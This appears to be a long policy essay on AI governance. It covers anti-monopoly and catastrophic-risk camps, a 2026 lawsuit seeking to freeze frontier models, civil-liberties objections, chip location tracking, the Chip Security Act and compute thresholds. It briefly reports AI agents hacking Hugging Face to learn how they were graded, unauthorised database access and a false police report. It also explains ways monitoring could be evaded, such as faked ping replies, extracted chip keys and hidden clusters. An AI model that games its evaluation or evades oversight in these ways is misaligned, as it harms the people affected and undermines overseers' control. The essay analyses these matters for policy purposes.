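Anti-monopolists favour reducing corporate power. *Artificial Power* credits contributions and feedback from Barry Lynn and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and from Gebru of DAIR, though they may not agree with everything in it. Brennan and colleagues welcomed the US Justice Department's attempt to make Google sell its Chrome browser and break up its advertising technology business, and warned that companies could use AI as cover for avoiding such measures.

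The two camps' aims can conflict here. Many proposals for preventing catastrophe depend on having only a few frontier developers and chip suppliers to monitor. Breaking up those developers, or helping many more to reach the frontier, could make a dangerous project harder to notice and intensify the race, though separating a browser from a search engine would do neither. A small number of companies is easier to supervise only if the government can say no to them. AI Now argues that public support for data centres is making AI companies too big to fail. If so, a regulator might hesitate to stop a dangerous project for fear of harming the economy.

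### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics have long said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate problems, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction.

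*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post focused on catastrophic risk, concluded that the claim that such risks distract from present harms "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified because the experiments measured what individuals worry about. A participant can become more worried about one risk without becoming less worried about another, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly takes the result as evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect funding, political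 agendas and the attention of regulators. Researchers would have to study budgets and the work of legislatures over several years to find out.

Some recent lawsuits over harm to users also raise catastrophic risk, which suggests that institutions can pursue both concerns together. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want financial penalties for the harm they allege, and an order against self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

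Campaigners may also have a practical reason to combine the two subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Their message testing supported the view that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### The lawsuit that joined the camps

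On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The nonprofits were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen is a consumer group that has fought corporate power for decades, and its co-presidents, Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert, are among the contributors to *Artificial Power*.

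The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices in general. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
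- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or enjoyment. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents from the past few months, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the possible end of civilisation and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong",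 whereas many critics of corporate power would have called such statements marketing.

AI Now feared that chief executives might gain a role in writing the law by telling senators that AI could kill everyone. Plaintiffs can use the same warnings in court as evidence that a company knew the danger and continued anyway. They need not accept every prediction. In a message to supporters, reposted by Sommer (2026), Public Citizen set aside some of the executives' "most grandiose claims" and argued that the recent incidents were serious enough. It wanted development of the most dangerous systems to stop until enforceable safety standards existed.

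The suit makes it hard to describe the debate as one between people who care about catastrophe and people who care about present harm, because someone who ranks those priorities differently from Public Citizen can still support the same court order. Whom people trust is often a better guide than their priorities to what they will oppose. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, accepted that unregulated AI might threaten humanity. But she wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead of the companies, and to avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players".

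A court-ordered freeze fits several of the harm-focused camp's premises unusually well. It would restrain the largest companies without requiring identity checks on their customers, and a judge would impose it whether or not the companies agreed. But it would not fully satisfy either camp. An order against five American companies would not bind developers in China, whom the MIRI team expected to catch up within months if the United States paused alone. And because the plaintiffs are trying to stop new models, a freeze would not help someone an existing hiring system has already rejected.

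## The case from civil liberties and open development

A court-ordered freeze on new models would let judges and officials decide who may build advanced AI. Some people distrust this control as much as they distrust AI companies, and would rather make both AI and defenses against it widely available.

Civil-liberties organisations, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), have long fought government limits on speech, and they judge AI rules by the same standards. Libertarians, including writers at the Cato Institute, also object to state control of markets. Advocates of open development, many of them programmers and researchers, want people to be able to download, study and change capable models.

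These allies disagree about what the state should do instead. Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, told Kentucky legislators on FIRE's behalf that existing free-speech law applies to AI rules, and his slides advised them to avoid regulation specific to AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants much more from government. In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves*, he regretted that the United States was unwilling to regulate AI companies even-handedly, and called for a public alternative to their models. Not all advocates of openness want every model published. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes biological and cyber risks seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies.

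### Why they distrust control

People write, learn and organise with computers, so a limit on a general-purpose computing tool also limits what they can say and find out. In June 2026, EFF objected to the export controls on Anthropic's models, arguing that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. It had opposed similar controls on encryption software in the 1990s. The objection applies whether or not a court would classify a model as speech, because people lose a tool for expressing themselves either way. EFF accepted that the cyber risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited rules, but it considered these controls excessive, partly because it thought other models had nearly caught up with Mythos.

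A second worry is that governments keep powers they acquire in an emergency. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, gave examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Officials also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some.

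Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill to cover only people who knowingly helped with a crime, and courts and later officials undid the encryption controls. The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days but kept the authority to issue another. Londoño (2026) wrote for Cato, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

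Officials might also use such powers to punish critics. EFF accused the Pentagon of doing this by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or spying on Americans. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In FIRE's own poll, *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share about government regulation of AI.

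Concentrating control of AI also creates single points of failure. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares relying on a few AI models to relying on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one worm could infect computers everywhere because they shared the same flaws. If only a few companies have the best models, only their researchers can do safety work that requires examining those models closely.

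People who hold this view think a government can punish harmful uses of AI without restricting AI itself. FIRE recommends starting with existing law and filling any real gaps with narrow rules about conduct. Fraud, defamation and discrimination are already unlawful whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. Because punishment would not deter every attacker, some advocates also support controls on dangerous materials and equipment.

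### Howard's "dislightenment"

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made most of these arguments in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). The essay began as a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposals.

Howard reasoned that licensing would do modest harm, by protecting a few companies, if AI stops well short of world-changing power, and far more harm if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can make a computer that is useless to a blackmailer. To prevent misuse, a regulator would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a filtered service, such as a chatbot. Insiders would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its workings and use it to build a better one, so their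 advantage would grow.

Other people would try to get the same advantage. Criminals could obtain the parameters through bribery or blackmail, and a large company could spend about $100 million training its own model. People who wanted power would seek jobs at the licensed companies or the government departments supervising them. Gamers could train a model by linking their graphics processors over the internet, so Howard thought enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers. He called the outcome "dislightenment", a retreat from the Enlightenment belief that a society is safer when ordinary people have education, votes and technology.

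Two parts of his argument are less convincing now than when he made them. He wrote "We have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. A law that applied only to the products a company sells would not have covered this incident.

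These errors don't undermine Howard's argument about power, because it assumes that AI becomes very capable. His hope for decentralised training looks weaker. According to Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, but AI developers get better results from ever larger data centres. In practice, open development at the frontier depends on a rich company or government choosing to publish a model, which is why Konwinski's commons would need so much money.

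In a June 2026 thread quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Howard responded to Anthropic's limits on using Fable for frontier AI research. He argued that a leading company that wants a slowdown should stop its own staff from using its best model for such research. He did not want a slowdown himself and would instead open up recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, to as many people as possible. The MIRI team would regard that as spreading the most dangerous activity of all.

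### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case against keeping AI in a few hands. They called AI "normal" to mean that it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, not that it is harmless. The effects of those technologies depended on how quickly people and institutions changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate their argument about misuse with a criminal who wants an employee's password. The criminal might ask a model to collect the employee's public posts and then write a friendly email mentioning them. A marketer could make the same requests. The model lacks the context to tell the two apart, so its developer must either block many honest users or let the criminal through. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences that an attacker meets later: email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems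 and trained staff. For biological weapons, they would screen attempts to buy the necessary materials.

Defenders can use AI too, and they often have an advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed unusual inputs to software to expose faults. If a developer trained its models to refuse such work, defenders would lose that help, while a determined government could still train a model for attack.

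Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to fail. Developers have published many of the methods for building capable models, a wealthy state can afford the training, and falling training costs would push a government towards ever harsher controls. If a model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count predictions of superintelligence among these beliefs, and prefer government measures that would help whether or not the predictions are right, such as funding research on AI risks, building early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and hiring technical experts.

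Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing open models would reduce the concentration of power if AI remains a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They call this tension "inescapable". In 2025 they advised promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos made the argument more urgent. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan said that an intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

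- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government.

When the Commerce Department issued its order three weeks later, officials acted on a fear of misuse, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Congress had no part in the decision. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026), a writer who had supported earlier attempts at AI oversight called export control the "least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

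Kapoor and Narayanan were less troubled by voluntary testing before release. They said it could give defenders more time if done well. But they thought the public would have similar capabilities within a few months, so they wanted immediate work to protect places with weak defences, such as schools, hospitals and power grids. Governments could pay people who report software flaws and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

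They acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience. Doing so requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. This difficulty explains the neglect, but it is also a serious weakness in their strategy, because a government that struggles with ordinary policymaking may not build the defences in time.

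Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers during development. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in ways to control those agents. They still think AI's dangers will become visible gradually, noting that the misbehaving agents attracted wide publicity while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

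In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience "must become central" and that they expected highly capable models to remain widely available. They agreed that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. This matters to their whole position because Narayanan (2026) had said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the idea of AI as normal technology holds unless such a discontinuity occurs.

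### Ball's fear of lock-in

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is sceptical of most AI regulation but not of AI's potential. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He also expected AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Ball thought a model was unlikely to turn against humanity by itself. He worried more that AI companies could become vastly more powerful than everyone else. He thought open models might prevent this, though he was willing to consider that such models might turn out to be terrible.

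Ball objects to ambitious early rules because they are hard to undo. His example is AI that keeps learning after its release. Existing oversight might need little change if developers achieved this by giving a model a much longer working memory, but the risks would be quite different if the model altered its own parameters as it worked. A legislator who guessed wrong about the method could create an institution for the wrong technology, and perhaps bring about the concentration of power that Ball fears.

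He would still prepare early for a well-defined threat. Governments know that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so it makes sense to replace it beforehand, and he thinks parts of biosecurity and cyberdefence are similar. He does not think liability is enough for terrorism, and said sarcastically of the terrorists behind a future pandemic, "I look forward to suing them." He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its milder successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that capabilities would improve quickly.

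The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits until the danger is clear might act too late. If it acts early, he said, it can learn from its mistakes and improve the rules each year. Ball's caution makes more sense if legislators seldom repair bad laws, and Wiblin conceded that they often fail to.

### Whether defences can arrive in time

Many people who focus on catastrophic risk also want resilience. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) complained that research on losing control of AI deals almost entirely with prevention, and proposed a framework for responding when prevention fails. The disagreement is over whether to let dangerous models spread before the defences are ready.

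Some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. A software company can publish a fix in a day, but a hospital may take months to install it. A contagious pathogen spreads on its own after one release, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and vaccinate people worldwide. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and authorise. The history of computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on heavily, is therefore poor evidence about how a biological attack would go.

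Their better answer is to stop the attacker from making the pathogen. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order can stop someone whether they learned the method from a leaked model, an open model or a textbook, and screening orders doesn't require anyone to read the public's conversations with chatbots. But the attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders, so governments would have to make screening nearly universal before capable models become widely available.

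Ordinary defences might also fail against an AI far more capable than any human criminal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) compares this with being targeted by Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password protects people from common thieves, but not from a state determined to reach them. On this view, developers must ensure that such an AI never becomes an adversary. The group also objects to dismissing catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", and compares this to how some people in the early weeks of COVID-19 thought a pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for.

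Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a superintelligence will appear without warning, and they do not promise that resilience would contain one. The public reaction to the 2026 incidents gives their doubt some support. But they misjudged how fast AI would improve at hacking and how careful companies would be, and society's time to prepare depends on both.

The case from civil liberties and open development is strongest against safeguards that stop working once someone copies or matches a restricted model. In June 2026, Schneier assumed that open-source models were less than a year behind the frontier, and said that the delay from a ban would help only if people used it to decide what to do. If a government restricts a model for a year but leaves hospital software vulnerable, hospitals will face much the same attack when the year ends, and the government will still have its new powers.

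## Tracking AI chips and large training runs

A government that wants to find dangerous AI projects has to learn something about who uses advanced chips, and how much privacy people lose depends on how much it has to learn. Supporters of monitoring often have in mind a record of where the chips are, while critics often fear that officials will end up inspecting what people compute. Inspection would reveal far more than a record of locations, and a government could also collect an amount of information between the two.

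### Four levels of intrusion

| Level | What officials learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where a chip is | Who controls it |
| Ownership | Which company has the chip, and how many others it has | Whether the company rents its chips out, and to whom |
| Usage | How much computing each customer buys, and when | Whether a customer is training an AI model or forecasting the weather |
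| Content | What a customer's program does, and perhaps its code and data | Whether anyone is using chips that officials have not found |

Suppose a company secretly trains a frontier model on 10,000 chips. Location checks might reveal that smugglers had supplied some of them. Ownership records could show that one company had collected thousands, and usage records could show that a single customer had kept them all busy for months. An inspector would need to know something about what the chips were computing to be sure that the customer was training AI. But the inspector could ignore almost all other customers, because very few use that much computing for that long.

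The United States already has a usage-based rule for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, described a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre outside the United States needs an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If these are the points that US export rules normally use, the limit is roughly the capacity of 760 H100s. To comply, the operator has to know where its customers are based and add up what they use.

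Nvidia collects similar information for its own purposes. Faisal relayed a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) for a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before allocating them chips. A customer who objects has few alternatives, since Nvidia designs most AI chips.

### How a ping locates a chip

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal, or "ping", sent to it over the internet:

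1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is random.
3. The server times the round trip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

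Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent about 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore by fibre. A chip in a data centre next to that server should reply in one or two milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, since the network may be busy, but a chip that never replies quickly should be inspected. A smuggler could fake a quick reply only by extracting the chip's secret key and using it in a machine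 in Singapore.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the water, and it can't distinguish an approved building from the one next door.

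A chip's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes mandatory tracking, points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. An official would also need ownership records to tell the two cases apart.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. Its stated aim is to stop smuggling, particularly to China, not to prevent an AI catastrophe. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it is meant to detect and prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to unauthorised countries and users. The same tools could help a government look for dangerous training runs, which is one reason groups concerned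 with catastrophic risk support the bill.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year and listed several acceptable methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
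- ping-based location checks
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable enough

The draft also allowed the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covered. It did not require security mechanisms for chips that companies do not market for AI data centres, so the record would not cover chips in people's homes.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year, chips sent abroad would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and audits alone could be enough. The department could require stronger mechanisms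 later, but perhaps not until four years after the bill became law.

Rehman, a blogger who wants an international pause in AI development, thinks this version is too weak. Inspections would be "periodic" instead of random, so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman also wants the record of locations and users to be compulsory, because inspectors could use it to verify a future treaty on AI. Critics of the bill could cite that argument as evidence that a record made for one purpose will be used for others.

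#### The defence and the objections

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which was written before the committee's version of the bill, makes the strongest case that the bill is modest. The advocacy group says the bill verifies where chips are, "not what they compute". A software update would be enough to add ping-based checks, which would run separately from the customer's work and could not read it or slow it down. Data centre operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, and power use can reveal when a company is training a model. Knowing a chip's location to within 50 miles reveals much less.

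The group also argues that tracking would let the United States sell more chips to its allies, because the country would no longer need to block sales to whole regions to stop smugglers. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If each chip could perform 10^15 FLOP per second and they all ran together at 40% of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

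The group said that companies would keep the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Both assurances fit the committee's March text less well than they fit the earlier drafts. The March text would require a report whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. It would also let the Commerce Department keep its own record of every exported chip.

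The group also overstates the bill by claiming that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Under the July 2025 draft, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, so no one can read the Act as an order to install one, but it doesn't ban them either.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticized the bill as introduced because any mechanism that outsiders can contact gives hackers something new to attack. American hospitals, power companies and armed forces would probably use the same chips as foreign customers, so hackers who found a flaw might learn where sensitive systems were or shut them down. Audits would avoid this danger, but inspectors cost more than software and would have to visit many sites.

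The center was also worried about "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing. The original bill told officials to study this and ways to disable illegally obtained chips. It did not require chips to have either feature, but it allowed the government to require additional mechanisms after the study. The July draft appears to delete both subjects from the study. It lets the study cover "any other method" of preventing diversion, so a future Secretary could probably still study workload verification.

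Opponents often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data. Each chip had a built-in way for the government to decrypt what its owner sent. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip. Only one commercial phone used it, and political support for it collapsed.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Clipper exposed the content of private communications, whereas a ping would expose only a rough location. This is a good answer as long as the government collects only location, but the comparison would be much fairer if it moved on to verifying workloads. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes the flaw Blaze found in Clipper as allowing unauthorised access, but Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. A mechanism can therefore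 burden honest users and still fail to catch the people it is meant for, as could happen if smugglers learn to fake a chip's location.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

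Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November, the company said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delays with server data. Tracking through a private contract may harm privacy as much as tracking under a law, and customers would lack the limits or judicial review that a legislature could provide.

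Foster intends to go further in 2027 and require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This is very close to a kill switch, so his plan gives opponents of the current bill a reason to fear later legislation. But Congress would have to pass that plan separately.

#### The bill in December 2026

By July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. News of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent gave the bills momentum in November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely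 To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Concern about China was driving the legislation far more than concern about losing control of AI.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) said that his was the last approval needed and that the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so its rules on reports, records and stronger mechanisms could still differ from the committee's.

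Even if the Act passes unchanged, it will be of limited use in preventing a catastrophe. It could make a secret cluster of American chips harder to assemble abroad. But it applies to exports, and the American companies at the frontier do much of their training in the United States. Monitoring those companies would require a different law, which would probably have to cover more than the location of chips.

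### Checking a computation without reading it

Customers would lose much less privacy if an inspector could learn only whether a computation broke the rules. Engineers can attempt this in several ways, but each involves a tradeoff.

One approach relies on trusted hardware. In a process called remote attestation, modern AI chips can calculate a fingerprint of the software they are running and sign it with their secret key, so that someone elsewhere can check that the software is what the operator promised. A regulator and a cloud company could agree on a small monitoring program and publish its code. The chip would attest that the program was running, and the program would report only whether a customer had trained a model above the legal limit. The customer's own code and data would stay encrypted. The weakness is that a chip's owner can take as long as they like to take it apart. Researchers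 have repeatedly extracted keys from earlier kinds of trusted hardware, and a government hiding a military project would have far more money than those researchers had.

A cryptographic proof does not require anyone to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its code and data, which commits it to using them without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an inspector confirm a statement about the hidden information without seeing it, such as that running this code on this data used less than 10^26 FLOP. The proof is quick to check, but producing it can take thousands of times as much computing as the original task, which rules it out for frontier training.

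Inspectors could also repeat small parts of a training run. The developer would divide the run into segments and record a fingerprint of the model at the end of each. An inspector would choose some segments at random, run them again and compare the results with the recorded fingerprints. If the developer had falsified one segment in a hundred, an inspector who checked 100 of them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false segment. To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to check about 300, and the developer would have to give up more privacy by handing over three times as much of its code and data. Running the checks on a sealed computer that both sides trust would reduce the loss of privacy, but both sides would have to agree that nobody had tampered with it.

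Restricting the hardware could also remove the need to inspect the computation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND to limit which other chips a chip can communicate with, or how many. People could use a small group of chips however they liked but could not link thousands of them for a frontier training run. This would keep their computations private, but the chips they bought would be permanently restricted.

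All the methods that examine computations apply only to chips that the inspector knows about. Even a perfect proof about one data centre is no evidence about a hidden one. People who want to keep the content of computations private have a reason to accept good records of where chips are and who owns them, because inspectors who can't account for the chips are likely to demand much more intrusive searches.

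### Who a compute threshold spares

Supporters of monitoring usually promise that it will affect only giant companies, and at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, arithmetic supports them. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and a training run uses 40% of this on average, because chips spend time waiting for data, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold in about 290 days. Eight chips, which fit in one server, would need nearly 1,000 years. No hobbyist and hardly any university laboratory could cross the threshold by accident.

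The promise that compute thresholds will affect only the largest developers is weaker for specialised models. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, which eight chips could reach in about a year. Many university laboratories could afford that. A lower threshold may well be right for biology, but it could cover those laboratories too.

Even the general threshold protects small users only while frontier abilities require a lot of computation. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, as the MIRI team estimated, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. The 10,000 chips in the example would finish that computation in less than four days, and 100 chips would finish it in about a year. A hundred chips is close to the size at which the team expected data centres to become hard to find, so a medium-sized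 company might be able to hide a project that only a large company can afford today.

The cost of using a capable model is falling even faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures show how soon everyone else can afford an ability that only rich customers can buy at first. They measure the cost of running models, not training them, so they are not a guide to how quickly a training threshold should fall.

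A model's abilities also depend on how much compute is used to run it. Developers get better answers by letting a trained model work on a problem for longer, or by having many copies work on it together. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. A threshold that counts only training compute omits the compute used to run the model, and two companies with the same model can have very different abilities if one can afford to run it a thousand times as much.

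Lowering the threshold would not be enough for regulators to keep track of the capability that worried them, because it would still leave out the computing that customers use to run models. To count that too, regulators would need usage records on hospitals, film studios and banks that have never trained a model, and identity checks to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

Keeping the threshold fixed is still useful if new dangers usually appear first in the largest models. Officials would learn of a capability while few companies had it, and could use the time to prepare defences. A legislature could protect small users by requiring a new vote before any regulator lowered the threshold or extended it from training models to running them. But some dangerous projects might go unmonitored while legislators debated, and supporters of a lower threshold would have to persuade the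 public that the added protection was worth the loss of privacy.

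## Identity checks on people who use computing power and AI models

An identity check confirms who a customer is but not what they intend, so a terrorist with a valid passport would pass. Checks can still help a company stop someone it has banned from returning under a new email address, notice that several accounts belong to one customer, and help the police trace an attack afterwards. Whether this is worth the loss of anonymity depends largely on who has to be checked. Some schemes would cover only companies that rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, while others cover people who use a chatbot.

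### Large customers of cloud companies

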